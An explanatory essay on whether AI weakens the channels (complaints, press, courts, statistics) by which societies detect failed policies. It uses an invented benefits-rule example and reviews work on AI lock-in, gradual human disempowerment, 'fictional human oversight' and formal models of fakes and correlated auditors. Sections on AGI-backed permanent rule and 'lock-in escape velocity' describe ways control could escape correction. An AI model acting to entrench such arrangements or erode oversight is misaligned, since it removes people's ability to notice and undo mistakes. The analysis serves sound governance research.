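# Does AI weaken the signals by which societies detect their mistakes?

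## How societies learn that a policy has failed

Governments make policy without fully knowing what its effects will be, and some policies fail. Error correction is the process by which a society notices such a failure, traces its cause and changes the policy. It depends on feedback signals, meaning information about a policy's effects that reaches people able to change it. These signals travel through feedback channels such as newspapers, complaints offices, opinion polls and courts. Researchers who study AI governance are asking whether AI is damaging or improving these channels. The question is especially important for decisions about AI itself. If a country gives a company or ministry control of very capable AI systems and the arrangement works badly, the country can correct it only if someone detects the problem.

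### One error, five steps

In an invented example, a national benefits agency tops up the wages of low-paid workers. In April it adopts a new rule under which software calculates each top-up as if the claimant's latest monthly pay will stay the same for a year. Ana, a care worker, normally earns 1,400 a month, but in April her employer also pays her 900 that it owed her from the winter. The software therefore uses 2,300 as her normal pay, and the agency cuts her top-up by 300 a month. Hers is one of 40,000 households in the same position. Five things have to happen before the agency can correct the mistake.

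1. The error harms someone. Ana is 300 short each month. She may not realise that anyone has made a mistake, since her letter gives the new amount without reasons and her pay did go up in April.
2. Someone records the harm. Ana phones the agency and a clerk logs the call. If she borrows from her sister instead, the harm is just as real and leaves no trace. Say that one household in twenty phones: that makes 2,000 log entries.
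3. The report reaches other people. Clerks in sixty local offices file the calls under "payment query", about 33 to an office. Somebody has to put them together, perhaps an analyst at head office, or a charity whose advisers compare notes.
4. Those people believe the report and trace it to the policy. Officials have rival explanations ready: Ana filled in the form wrongly, or a clerk slipped, or she is hiding income. Even an official who believes her knows only that she is short of money. To blame the rule, someone must compare claimants who received back pay in April with similar claimants who did not.
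5. Someone with power acts. The minister suspends the rule and the agency repays the money. An analyst who has worked out the cause but cannot get a meeting changes nothing.

Suppose the minister accepts in November that the rule is at fault. The detection delay is the time between when a failure starts and when people able to act recognize it. In this case it is seven months, and Ana has lost 2,100.

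A break at any step stops the correction, but some breaks are easier to mend later. If officials disbelieve a report, it still sits in a file, where a judge or a journalist may find it years afterwards. If nobody recorded the harm, there is nothing to find. (Governments have made real errors of this general kind with automated benefit systems.)

### The channels

Eight channels do most of the carrying, and they serve different steps.

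| Channel | How it might work in Ana's case | Steps it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Ana phones and a clerk logs the call | Recording; reaching the agency |
| Press | A reporter interviews Ana and questions the agency | Reaching others; tracing; pressure to act |
| Polls | Pollsters find more low-paid workers behind on rent | Recording; reaching others |
| Official statistics | Analysts see top-ups fall in April | Recording; tracing |
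| Courts | Ana's lawyer obtains the rule and a judge orders repayment | Recording; tracing; acting |
| Insiders | A programmer at the agency warns an auditor | Reaching others; tracing |
| Elections | Voters dismiss the government | Acting |
| People leaving | Claimants give up and stop claiming | Recording, but faintly |

Courts come closest to covering the whole chain, because a judge can compel the agency to produce documents, weigh the evidence and order a remedy. But they are slow, and they need a claimant who already suspects something. Elections put great pressure on governments but reveal almost nothing about what went wrong, because voters cannot specify on the ballot which benefit rule was at fault. Statistics can reveal a pattern that no single person could see, if someone looks in the right place. If the agency has three million claimants, cutting 300 a month from 40,000 of them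 lowers the average top-up by only 4 a month, which an analyst could easily mistake for noise.

Having several channels helps, since a reporter may pick up a problem that the complaints line missed. But the channels also depend on one another. Reporters find stories through complainants and insiders, and lawyers often find clients through the press. Damage to one channel can therefore weaken others, so counting channels overstates how well protected a society is.

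### Popper on small reforms and removable rulers

Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher of science, based his political theory on the expectation that governments will make mistakes. He held that all knowledge, including knowledge of society and physics, is conjecture, and that people improve it by finding its errors.

For policy, Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which a government changes one institution at a time, aims at a concrete problem such as unemployment, watches the effects and adjusts. His reformer moves step by step, "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved", as quoted by the economics website Econlib. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he wanted reforms kept small so that effects could be traced to their causes. If a government changes one benefit rule in April and rent arrears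 jump in May, the rule is an obvious possible cause. If it rewrites benefits, taxes and housing law together, nobody can tell which change did the damage.

He opposed utopian planners, who want to rebuild a whole society to a blueprint. On his account, such a plan produces more surprises than smaller reforms do, and it also concentrates power in a few hands. Rulers with concentrated power tend to become hostile to public criticism, and by silencing it they lose the information they need about what their plan is doing.

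The line between piecemeal and utopian reform is hard to draw. When Popper wrote his main political books in the 1930s and 1940s, he himself counted at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. Cornelissen (2014) raises a deeper difficulty in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*. A scientific attitude can help people choose the means to an agreed end, but people in politics also disagree about ends, and Popper's strict separation of facts from decisions leaves him no rational way to settle those disagreements. In Ana's case, for example, the rule is working if the minister's aim was to cut spending. Other critics object that some problems can be solved only by making several changes at once, because each small change alone has no measurable effect.

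In *From the archives*, an essay for *The Economist*, Popper (1988) replaced the old question of who should rule with the question of how to constitute a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without violence. In an article for the German magazine *Der Spiegel* (1987), he had divided all states into those where people can do this and those where they cannot. He argued that the power to dismiss a government limits the harm a bad one can do. He did not claim that majorities are usually right.

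Voters can dismiss a government for a failure only if they can trace the failure to it, as Popper recognized. He wanted election day to be a "Day of Judgment" on a government fully responsible for its record, and he opposed proportional representation partly because coalition partners can each blame the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he overlooked a similar problem in the United States, where one party seldom controls the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Popper also conceded that civil servants are difficult, if not impossible, to hold to account. This matters in Ana's case, because officials probably drafted the rule and would keep their posts after an election.

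### Deutsch on steering

Popper's theory explains why criticism matters but explains less about how information moves through a government. Karl Deutsch (1912–1992), a political scientist from Prague who made his career in the United States, studied this question. *Karl Wolfgang Deutsch* (Merritt, Russett and Dahl, 2001) recounts how he drew out the political implications of cybernetics, the study of control and communication that Norbert Wiener had developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

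In *The Nerves of Government* (1963), Deutsch treated governing as steering. A helmsman turns the wheel, sees how far the ship is still off course and turns again. The information about the remaining gap is feedback, and Deutsch distinguished three forms. Negative feedback opposes overshooting, as when reports of underpaid claimants lead a benefits agency to ease its cuts. Amplifying feedback reinforces whatever the system is already doing, as when the agency counts every cut as an overpayment prevented and takes the growing total as a reason to extend the rule behind the cuts. Goal-changing feedback alters the aim, as Parliament might if it concluded from claimants' complaints that low-paid workers need a steady income more than an exactly calculated one.

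This view of government reveals faults that have nothing to do with dishonesty or repression. Merritt and colleagues list communications overload and self-closure among Deutsch's subjects. Self-closure is a country's growing preoccupation with itself, which he gauged by comparing its internal communications with its external ones. An agency whose staff can read 200 complaints a month is overloaded by 2,000, even if every one is true. Delay also does harm. A helmsman whose compass reading is ten minutes old will keep turning after the ship has reached the right heading. *Momentum and control*, a conceptual paper in the same tradition, argues that lags and distortions easily overwhelm democracies whose working concepts date from the nineteenth century. It relies on examples from the news rather than measurement, but it is a useful caution against assuming that the channels worked well before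 AI.

Correcting a failed policy also takes more than good information, since a ministry may know that a rule has failed and have nothing to put in its place. *An Analysis of Congressional Process* (Powell, 1985) models the United States Congress on Deutsch's ideas. It singles out Deutsch's "creative intelligence function", the ability to invent and carry out fundamentally new policies when conditions change.

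### Hirschman on leaving and complaining

A policy can fail without drawing many complaints, because dissatisfied people may leave instead of staying to object. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice. He arrived at the distinction by asking why Nigeria's railways performed badly even though trucks were competing for their freight. *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, an article from the Conference Board, an American business-research organisation, retells his explanation. The businesses with the most cause to complain, and potentially the loudest, had quickly moved their cargo to trucks, so the railways lost the customers whose complaints might have led to improvements. The managers did not much mind losing them, because the railways were a subsidised state enterprise.

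Exit signals a failure only if someone counts the departures and cares about them, and even then it doesn't show why people left. Hirschman added loyalty, an attachment that makes people slower to leave and so gives them more time to use voice, his term for complaining.

Ana cannot take her claim to a rival agency, so she has to rely almost entirely on voice. She can also stop claiming, but if thousands of people do that, the agency's caseload and spending both fall, and a minister could read the figures as a success.

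### Undoing a decision on paper and in practice

An AI settlement is a lasting arrangement that determines who controls advanced AI and under what rules. It might be a treaty, a licensing law, a state monopoly, or just a commercial position that nobody manages to challenge.

Suppose a parliament gives a single authority the sole right to run the most capable AI systems, and any later parliament can repeal the law by a simple majority. The arrangement has full formal reversibility, the legal or technical possibility of undoing a decision. But the authority's systems both plan hospital services and compile the health figures that members of parliament use to judge the results, and outside researchers have no access to the underlying records. The systems serve rural patients badly, but the published figures do not show it, so hardly anyone knows about the problem and a majority for repeal never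 forms.

This arrangement lacks practical correctability, the likelihood that a mistaken decision will be noticed and undone in time. Practical correctability depends on all five steps, whereas formal reversibility concerns only what the law or the technology allows at the last one. Practical correctability is also a matter of degree, and any estimate of it must specify a date. Repeal might be simple after two years, but after fifteen the hospitals may employ nobody who remembers how to plan without the systems. The country would pass Popper's test throughout, since its voters could still dismiss the government peacefully. It is disputed whether hidden failures could make such a settlement permanent in practice.

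### Four suspected causes of damage

Those who worry that AI weakens error correction have four main causes in mind.

- Synthetic media, meaning text, images, audio or video produced by AI, could bury real reports under invented ones and make true evidence easier to dismiss as fake, so that fewer reports reach others and fewer people believe them.
- Reliance on AI for knowledge could leave people unaware that anything is wrong, or satisfied with a mistaken explanation, which would affect recording and tracing.
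- Opaque automated decisions could prevent both Ana and her clerk from seeing how the software arrived at its figure, which would again affect recording and tracing.
- Weaker public criticism, whether it comes from censorship, fear or shrinking newsrooms, would leave fewer people to pass reports on and less pressure on anyone to act.

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) combine several of these suspicions in their position paper *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, using a scheme taken partly from Deutsch. They divide the work of institutions into input from citizens, processing, and feedback. By "feedback" they mean that institutions announce decisions that the public can then contest, whereas Deutsch's feedback runs from the effects of a decision back to the people who made it. They argue that AI-generated material can saturate the input while automation hides the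 processing, until decisions no longer reflect what the public asked for, even though the institutions go on functioning. On their account, this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user intended, because the damage comes from the volume of use.

AI might also restore signals that a policy has failed. A program that read all 2,000 of the agency's call notes overnight could find that every caller had received back pay in April, a pattern that a clerk with 33 calls would probably miss.

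## The argument that hidden failures make reversible decisions permanent

In the invented case of the authority that both plans hospitals and compiles the health figures, parliament could repeal the law at any time and never saw a reason to. Several groups of researchers worry that real AI settlements could go the same way. Most of them develop only part of the argument, but the parts fit together as follows:

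1. The people who design an AI settlement are fallible, so some of what they decide will probably be mistaken.
2. A society corrects such a mistake only if people able to change the settlement can see that it is failing.
3. AI may weaken the feedback channels that would show them the failure.
4. The settlement becomes harder to undo as time passes.
5. A society may therefore keep the legal right to reverse a mistaken settlement and never use it, or try to use it too late.

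According to this argument, a government has to discover the failure and act on it while it can still undo the settlement. AI could delay discovery, and growing dependence on the settlement could shorten the time available. A country with good feedback channels might act in time even if its settlement quickly becomes hard to undo, and so might a country with poor channels whose settlement stays easy to undo.

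The argument assumes only that AI may weaken the channels, so it shows only that a permanent mistake is possible. Showing that one is likely would require knowing how much AI weakens them and how quickly settlements become hard to reverse.

Hardly anyone disputes that designers are fallible. The claim that correction needs visible failures is close to true by definition, because a government cannot deliberately fix a mistake it doesn't know about. But some mistakes are removed without anyone noticing them. A law with an expiry date lapses whether or not anyone has noticed any harm, and a new government may scrap its predecessor's scheme out of rivalry and remove an unnoticed fault.

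The claims that AI weakens feedback channels and that settlements harden are both empirical. Researchers can already test the first with experiments and the records of complaints offices, pollsters and auditors. The second is more difficult to test because no AI settlement is old enough to study over decades, so the evidence has to come from models or the history of other institutions.

### What different authors expect to go wrong

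Errors can go uncaught because the people who should check have stopped checking. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes failures that look plausible, spread across many parts of an organisation and build up slowly. Such failures also "degrade correction" by weakening the people and procedures that would have caught them. One mechanism is what the paper calls calibration debt, a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance they can independently justify. Suppose a hospital planner checks an AI system's forecasts closely for a month and finds no errors. She checks fewer the next month, and by the end of the year she signs them without reading. The forecasts may still be as bad for rural districts as they were at the start, but severe errors are too rare to restore her caution. If her managers then send her 400 forecasts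 a day, she cannot check them all even if she wants to. The paper calls this "fictional human oversight", because the reviewer no longer has the practical capacity to judge independently.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, whose scheme of input, processing and feedback appeared earlier, are more concerned with dealings between citizens and the state. A government office that receives a flood of AI-written submissions may demand more complicated forms or charge for quick handling. Those barriers reduce the volume, but they also keep out people with a real complaint but little time.

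They also expect automated decisions to be hard to audit, because of three problems that make each other worse. A lawyer can cross-examine a human official, but nobody can reliably confirm that the reasons an AI system gives are the ones that produced its decision. The system may make millions of decisions, far more than courts can review individually. Trade secrecy may also prevent investigators from examining the model. None of these problems requires AI to replace human workers completely, so the damage could occur with present technology.

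Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider much more extensive automation. On their account, people influence economies, cultures and states explicitly, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems cannot run without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens productive, and soldiers may refuse to fire on their fellow citizens. If AI systems do the work, generate the tax revenue and staff the security forces, the government loses those reasons to care about its citizens. The paper compares this to "rentier states", which depend less on their citizens because they live on oil or similar revenues. Changes in one part of society would speed up changes in the others. For example, companies that grew rich from automation could lobby against limits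 on it. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

This danger differs from a hidden failure because people in such a state might see exactly what was wrong and have no means of changing it. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. Their answer is mostly about why people would fail to stop it, which is that economic pressure spills over into politics and culture and defeats resistance. Their paper therefore supports the claim that settlements become harder to reverse more than the claim that failures stay hidden.

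In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), the law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue that courts, universities and newspapers can adapt and correct mistakes because their members question rules and sometimes refuse orders. They say AI erodes these people's expertise, isolates them from colleagues and removes "points of contestation" from decisions. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a system error. An organisation that replaces someone like Petrov with software loses a person who might have warned it of a mistake.

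Hartzog and Silbey conclude that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions", which goes much further than the argument about hidden failures requires. They rely partly on the claim that AI rarely generates truly original ideas, which is out of date. The Petrov story is also a weak basis for generalising, because people remember him for doing something unusual.

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they are supposed to work. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect AI help and no help. Paul Horwitz, reviewing both pieces for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, thinks this reply somewhat misses the point of their essay. But he agrees that institutions were already in decline, and suggests that AI may be speeding it up. Perlman's point applies to every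 claim that AI weakens a feedback channel. AI's effect on a complaints office or newspaper should be judged against how that institution would work without AI, including its existing faults.

All these papers support their arguments with selected studies and cases, and none estimates how common the damage is. Kasneci and Kasneci say that they offer a framework and do not claim that the failures they describe are equally frequent or severe in every field. The papers can make it plausible that a channel would fail in a certain way, but they cannot show how many have failed that way.

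### How a settlement hardens

An arrangement can become hard to undo simply because people lose the skills they would need to replace it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in abilities that they think AI will soon take over, which makes that outcome more likely. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people lose skills to AI much faster than they can regain them. In the model, a society that delegates a skill to AI for a decade needs centuries of practice without AI to recover it. There is no comparable record from a real society.

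*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a speculative scenario in which government suffers a similar loss around 2049. Institutions keep moving resources to whatever has most recently caused outrage, until they can no longer contest what automated systems decide. To rebuild that ability, they would have to compete for money with the systems that had replaced it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, people would probably keep more of their work and more of the skills needed to take back control.

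People in power may also make a settlement harder to reverse on purpose. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, ask how long an institution could last with the help of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They define lock-in by probability, so that an important feature of the future is locked in once the uncertainty about its long-run outcome narrows to a much smaller set of realistic possibilities. They chose this over a definition that requires the feature to be almost impossible to change. On their definition, a society could lock in a settlement even if every voter kept the legal power to end it, as long as voters were very unlikely to use that power.

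Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve an institution's goals for millions of years. The institution could store copies of its AI systems in many places, so that no local disaster destroyed them all. Whenever a system's goals might have drifted, the institution could consult an unaltered copy of the original. Many past regimes fell to foreign armies, coups by their own supporters or quarrels over succession. A world government run by loyal AI systems that never aged would face none of these threats. They stress that they claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely.

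They also describe a more attractive design, an institution that only a few approved processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection, can change. The argument about hidden failures applies to this design. If voting is the only way left to change an institution, correcting its mistakes depends on what voters know. Poor information would do more harm there than in an ordinary country, where a coup, a foreign rival or collapse may end a bad arrangement even if voters haven't recognised that it is bad.

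A government's rule can become permanent without anyone planning that from the start. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity". He imagines that the leaders of a world government can make it very probable that they will stay in power for 10 years, then use that time to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. The point of no return may therefore come well before anyone has the technology for indefinite rule.

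The leaders are much more likely to stay in power if the periods lengthen. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period. If every period lasts 10 years, they must survive 31 of them to rule for 310 years, and their chance of doing so is 0.95³¹, or about 20 per cent. If each period is twice as long as the last, five periods (10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 years) cover the same 310 years, and their chance is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. A failure that comes to light in the first decade is therefore much more likely to bring down the government than one that comes to light in the second century.

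MacAskill thinks the same process could work in a society's favour. A country might pause the development of advanced AI for one month and then decide whether to extend the pause. A global convention might adopt a temporary constitution that lasts a year. Opponents of an ordinary law must assemble a majority to repeal it, but if the law has an expiry date, its supporters must assemble one to renew it. Expiry dates help only partly with hidden failures, because a parliament that sees no problem may renew the arrangement every year without debate.

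### Objections and replies

The usual objections leave the fallibility of designers alone and go after the other premises.

Faults that are hard to notice can be expensive. The back-pay error in Ana's case was small for each household but cost claimants 12 million a month in total. Some failures would be obvious without statistics, such as a hospital system letting thousands of patients die in a week. If all serious failures were this obvious, weaker channels could hide only minor ones, which a society can live with. But Kasneci and Kasneci make the good point that organisations rarely adopt obviously broken systems on a large scale, so the faults that survive into widespread use are more likely to be hard to notice.

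Kulveit and colleagues add that the usual measures of success could improve while people lost influence over a fast-growing economy. They point out that researchers lack an outside standard for judging how well whole societies serve people. They also argue that harmful regimes used to break down because they needed people to run them. A state with AI workers and soldiers might keep functioning, and then even the clearest sign of failure, collapse, would be missing. Still, the objection is right about sudden harm that strikes many people at once. Hidden failure is mainly a danger when harm is slow or widely scattered, or has several plausible causes.

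Societies also have several independent ways to detect mistakes. Investors withdraw money from failing firms, voters know how long they waited for an ambulance, and citizens can compare their own country with its neighbours. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. Besides providing information, rival states keep alternative arrangements in working order.

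Kulveit and colleagues reply that markets, states and cultures can corrupt each other as easily as they correct each other. For decades, for example, the tobacco industry used its profits to influence laws and public attitudes. A state that supported everyone who had lost their wages to AI would protect them from the market but gain economic power over them.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also warn that the watchers may all come to depend on the same few AI models. They cite Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result showing that a majority is more reliable than any single voter if each voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent. Independence matters for watchers too. Three watchers who each miss a certain failure half the time will all miss it one time in eight if their errors are independent, but half the time if they all repeat one model's answer.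 Private conversations with AI may make these correlated errors harder to discover. When a newspaper prints something false, its competitors can say so in public, but nobody else reads an assistant's replies to its user.

The protection that independent watchers give therefore depends on how widely the settlement applies. Outsiders could judge a national settlement fairly easily if neighbouring countries had chosen differently. The objection is much weaker for a worldwide settlement, because there would be no other society to compare it with.

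A different complaint is that the information needed to correct a mistake is often available. Governments may know about a failure and leave it alone, as officials did in some of the automated benefit systems discussed later. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, uses the term "authoritative corrigibility" for an institution's ability to respond to a well-founded challenge with a decision that can change practice. This requires a way to record the evidence and access to a responsible authority. The authority must give reasons that others can review, and must have the power to carry out its decision.

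The best reply is that willingness to act depends partly on who else knows. A minister can safely ignore an internal report if no journalist or opposition member learns of it, so weak public channels can cause inaction even among well-informed officials. But this reply does not cover cases where the public knows too and powerful beneficiaries block the change. Correction still needs visible failures in those cases, but visibility is not enough, and the mistaken settlement might become permanent even with better feedback channels.

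AI may also make failures easier to find, as some of its present uses suggest. If it helps detection more than it harms it, the premise that AI weakens the channels for detecting failures is false on balance. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that automated oversight can solve the problem. It would need faithful explanations and reliable ways to spot anomalies, which they consider harder to achieve than the automated decisions themselves. They add that at some point a human must understand and trust the overseeing system.

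This reply is weaker than it looks, because an auditor can often find a bad rule from its results, as in Ana's case, without any explanation from the software that applies it. Human auditors also need checking, and societies manage this with overlapping checks that are imperfect but good enough.

A better reply is that whoever runs a settlement may be able to decide whether anyone examines it. The hospital authority could easily have an AI system search its records for neglected rural districts, but outside researchers had no records to search. AI could therefore make a society better at finding errors in general while the settlement itself goes unexamined.

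Only measurement can show which effect is larger. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest planting known errors in an organisation's work and counting how many the reviewers catch. They would also record how long organisations take to detect failures and what share of wrong outputs someone corrects before they affect later decisions. Running the same tests in similar offices with and without AI would provide the comparison Perlman asked for.

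## What formal models say about weakened signals

Until someone runs such tests, models can show which measurements would matter most. The first four models here are only illustrations with invented numbers. Researchers have also published larger models of how AI could degrade what a society knows, and of why some rulers tolerate a critical press.

### Belief and attention

Suppose 5 per cent of a government's policies are failing. A damaging report, such as a video of an unstaffed hospital ward, appears for 90 per cent of failing policies and for 1 per cent of sound ones. Out of 1,000 policies, 50 are failing, and 45 of those produce a report. The 950 sound policies produce 9.5 reports. An official who sees a report should therefore put the chance of failure at 45/54.5, or about 83 per cent.

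If easily made fakes raise the 1 per cent to 30 per cent, the sound policies produce 285 reports and the chance of failure given a report falls to 45/330, or about 14 per cent. The true reports are as numerous and accurate as before, but the official has less reason to believe any one of them. Her trust falls just as much if she merely thinks that fakes are this common. A dishonest minister can then benefit by dismissing true evidence as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend.

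Further independent reports can make up for the fakes, but copies of the same video count as only one report. Before the fakes, one report multiplied the odds of failure by 90 (90 per cent divided by 1 per cent). Now it multiplies them by 3, so four independent reports multiply them by 81 and raise the official's estimate of the chance of failure to 81 per cent.

Often nobody evaluates a report at all. Imagine an ombudsman's office that can investigate 50 complaints a month and receives 100, all of them real, so it finds half of the real cases. Then 900 fake complaints arrive as well, and staff cannot tell them from real ones without investigating. If staff pick 50 of the 1,000 at random, they will find only about 5 real cases.

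How much this matters depends on how many people each fault has harmed. If 40 of the 100 real complaints concern the same fault, the office still has about an 88 per cent chance of investigating at least one of them. If only two do, the fakes reduce that chance from 75 per cent to 10 per cent. Fakes therefore hide rare faults much more effectively than common ones. A filter that removed nine in ten fakes and no real complaints would raise the number of real complaints the office investigates to about 26.

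### Shared mistakes

If three auditors each miss 10 per cent of faults, and their misses are independent, all three will miss a given fault 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Suppose that half the time all three instead adopt the judgement of one AI system, which also misses 10 per cent. The chance that all three miss a fault rises to about 5 per cent (half of 10 per cent plus half of 0.1 per cent). Each auditor is as accurate as before, but together they miss about fifty times as many faults. Hiring more auditors would hardly help if they used the same system.

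Multiplying the three chances is valid only if the auditors meet the independence condition in Condorcet's jury theorem, which requires that, given the facts of a case, one auditor's mistake does not make another's more likely. Auditors can meet this condition and still always agree, if they are always right. Independence does not help a group whose members are usually wrong. If each of three independent voters is right 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right only about 35 per cent of the time, and a larger group does worse.

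The damage is smaller if two of the three auditors must object before anyone acts. Under that rule, independent auditors already let 2.8 per cent of faults through, and sharing the AI system half the time raises that to 6.4 per cent.

### Delay

Suppose the cost of undoing a bad AI settlement starts at 1 and doubles every two years, while the benefit of undoing it stays at 8. Reversal is then worthwhile only for the first six years. If people recognise the failure after three years, reversal costs 2.8 and is still clearly worthwhile, although they have suffered the harm in the meantime. If they take seven years, it costs 11.3, and a government that compares costs with benefits will leave the settlement in place permanently.

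Doubling the benefit to 16 adds only two years to this window, whereas slowing the rise in cost to a doubling every four years adds six. But if the harm grows as fast as the cost of reversal, the window never closes.

Fake reports can make officials wait for more evidence until it is too late to correct a mistake. Suppose officials act once they are 80 per cent sure of a failure, and one independent report arrives each year. Before fakes appear, one report is enough, so they act after one year. Once fakes are circulating, they need four reports and act after four years, which is still in time. If a report arrives only every two years, the fakes delay action from year two to year eight, and the mistake becomes permanent.

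### Errors that return through AI

The numbers in these illustrations stay fixed, but in practice AI systems learn from material that earlier AI systems helped to produce, so errors could build up. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model this loop. In each round, people get some of their information from each other and some from AI. Communication between people can magnify errors, through resharing for example, while checking removes some. Developers then retrain the AI partly on what society has come to believe. Whether errors die out depends on this quantity:

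(1 − d) × [(1 − u) × a + u × (1 − f)]

Here d is the share of error that people discard each round, u is the share of their information that comes from AI, a is the factor by which human communication magnifies errors, and f is the share of AI error that a regulator filters out. Errors shrink towards zero if the result is below 1 and grow without limit if it is above 1.

Bos and Bosi's equation does not support their conclusion that regulators must filter more as AI use rises in a society that would be stable without AI. Such a society is stable because (1 − d) × a is below 1. AI use replaces part of that number with (1 − d) × (1 − f), which is also below 1, so the weighted average stays below 1 even with no filtering. For example, if people discard 20 per cent of error and communication magnifies it by 1.2, the result is 0.96 without AI and 0.88 when unfiltered AI supplies half of all information.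 Errors grow without limit in this model only where human communication already magnifies them faster than people discard them.

AI could still cause a collapse if it made people check less. In the same example, if reliance on AI cut the share of error people discard from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, the result would rise from 0.88 to about 1.05 and errors would grow. AI's effect on checking therefore matters more here than the amount of AI content.

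Bos and Bosi also consider an AI system with a constant bias that developers never correct. With the original numbers, society's error would settle at about 77 per cent of the system's error, so people would stay wrong without getting steadily worse. Homophily, the tendency of people to talk mainly to others like themselves, makes errors last longer inside separate communities but doesn't change the threshold for collapse. The equations are approximations for small errors, so they can show when errors start to grow but not where the growth would end.

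People can also settle on a wrong belief without any runaway growth. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that repeatedly averages people's beliefs and feeds the average back to them. Everyone starts with one imperfect observation and afterwards learns only from other people and the AI. They always end up agreeing, but sometimes on the wrong answer. Suppose that urban patients outnumber rural patients two to one and that both groups rely on the AI equally. If the system gives urban views more than 80 per cent of the weight, the eventual consensus is further from the truth than it would be without AI. This error grows as people learn more from their own group and less from the other.

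Giving rural patients extra weight does not reliably solve the problem, because the right amount depends on how segregated the groups are. If developers update the system quickly, it keeps learning from beliefs it has just shaped, and no range of weights improves learning across all the societies in the analysis. Such a range does exist when updates are slower. Using a separate system for each topic, trained on the people who know that topic first-hand, improves learning in every case.

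The wrong consensus lasts partly because nobody in the model receives new evidence after the start. A real hospital system that serves rural patients badly keeps producing evidence of the problem, because more patients receive poor care. The model therefore fits questions that people settle once better than failures that keep hurting them.

### People who stop learning

New evidence is of little use if nobody understands it. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar ask what happens when AI removes the need to learn. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how benefit rules work, from knowledge of a particular situation, such as why Ana's payment fell. An adviser who works through Ana's case acquires both, and some of what she learns about the rules reaches other advisers. But her aim is to help Ana, so she does less of this work if an AI system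 can supply the answer. Ana may get equally good help, but the advisers' shared understanding of the rules shrinks, because the rules keep changing and that understanding must be constantly renewed.

In the model, advice about a particular case is worthless to someone with no general knowledge. When the shared stock of general knowledge shrinks, the reward for learning therefore falls, so people learn less and add less to the stock. Whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1 per cent. The critical value is 4, at which halving the reward would cut effort to a sixteenth.

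The threshold of 4 comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain the stock of knowledge, X, with the effort people choose. When X is close to zero, the needed effort is proportional to X², and the chosen effort is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, chosen effort shrinks faster than needed effort as X falls, so a small stock falls to zero. The threshold depends on how effort produces public knowledge, and would be 8 if the public contribution rose only with the square root of effort.

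Above the threshold, a society may either keep a large stock of knowledge or fall into a trap where it has none, depending on how much it starts with. If AI becomes accurate enough, the trap becomes the only outcome. Below the threshold, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but there is no trap. If AI advice became less accurate, people would learn more and the stock would recover from any level above zero, so a society could lose a lot of knowledge and still correct its course.

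Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that produces general knowledge itself. In that case, a collapse leaves a little knowledge rather than none. AI systems already make discoveries in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. Automatically verifying whether a benefit rule harms people is much harder, so AI may do less to replace human understanding on such questions.

The proposed remedy is a temporary ban on AI advice to rebuild general knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on the advice's accuracy. Setting the cap would be risky, because where the trap exists and people share knowledge very widely, the best level of accuracy is at least 80 per cent of the level that causes collapse. A small misjudgement could therefore cause collapse. In the model, better sharing of what people learn raises welfare without a cap. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective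 knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the work, adds that compulsory professional training can keep people learning, in which case AI erodes shared knowledge but doesn't eliminate it.

The main weakness is that the elasticity is unknown, as Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. They consider the mechanism credible and cite evidence from Stack Overflow, a public programming forum. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, questions there fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites and to regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. But programmers may have moved the same reasoning into private chats, where researchers cannot see it. They may also have spent the time they saved on harder problems and shared those results.

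In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model replaces each generation completely with an identical one, and argues that overlapping generations would change its conclusions about stability. Older advisers who learned the rules before AI could indeed keep teaching them, which would at least slow the loss, though the young would still need a reason to learn.

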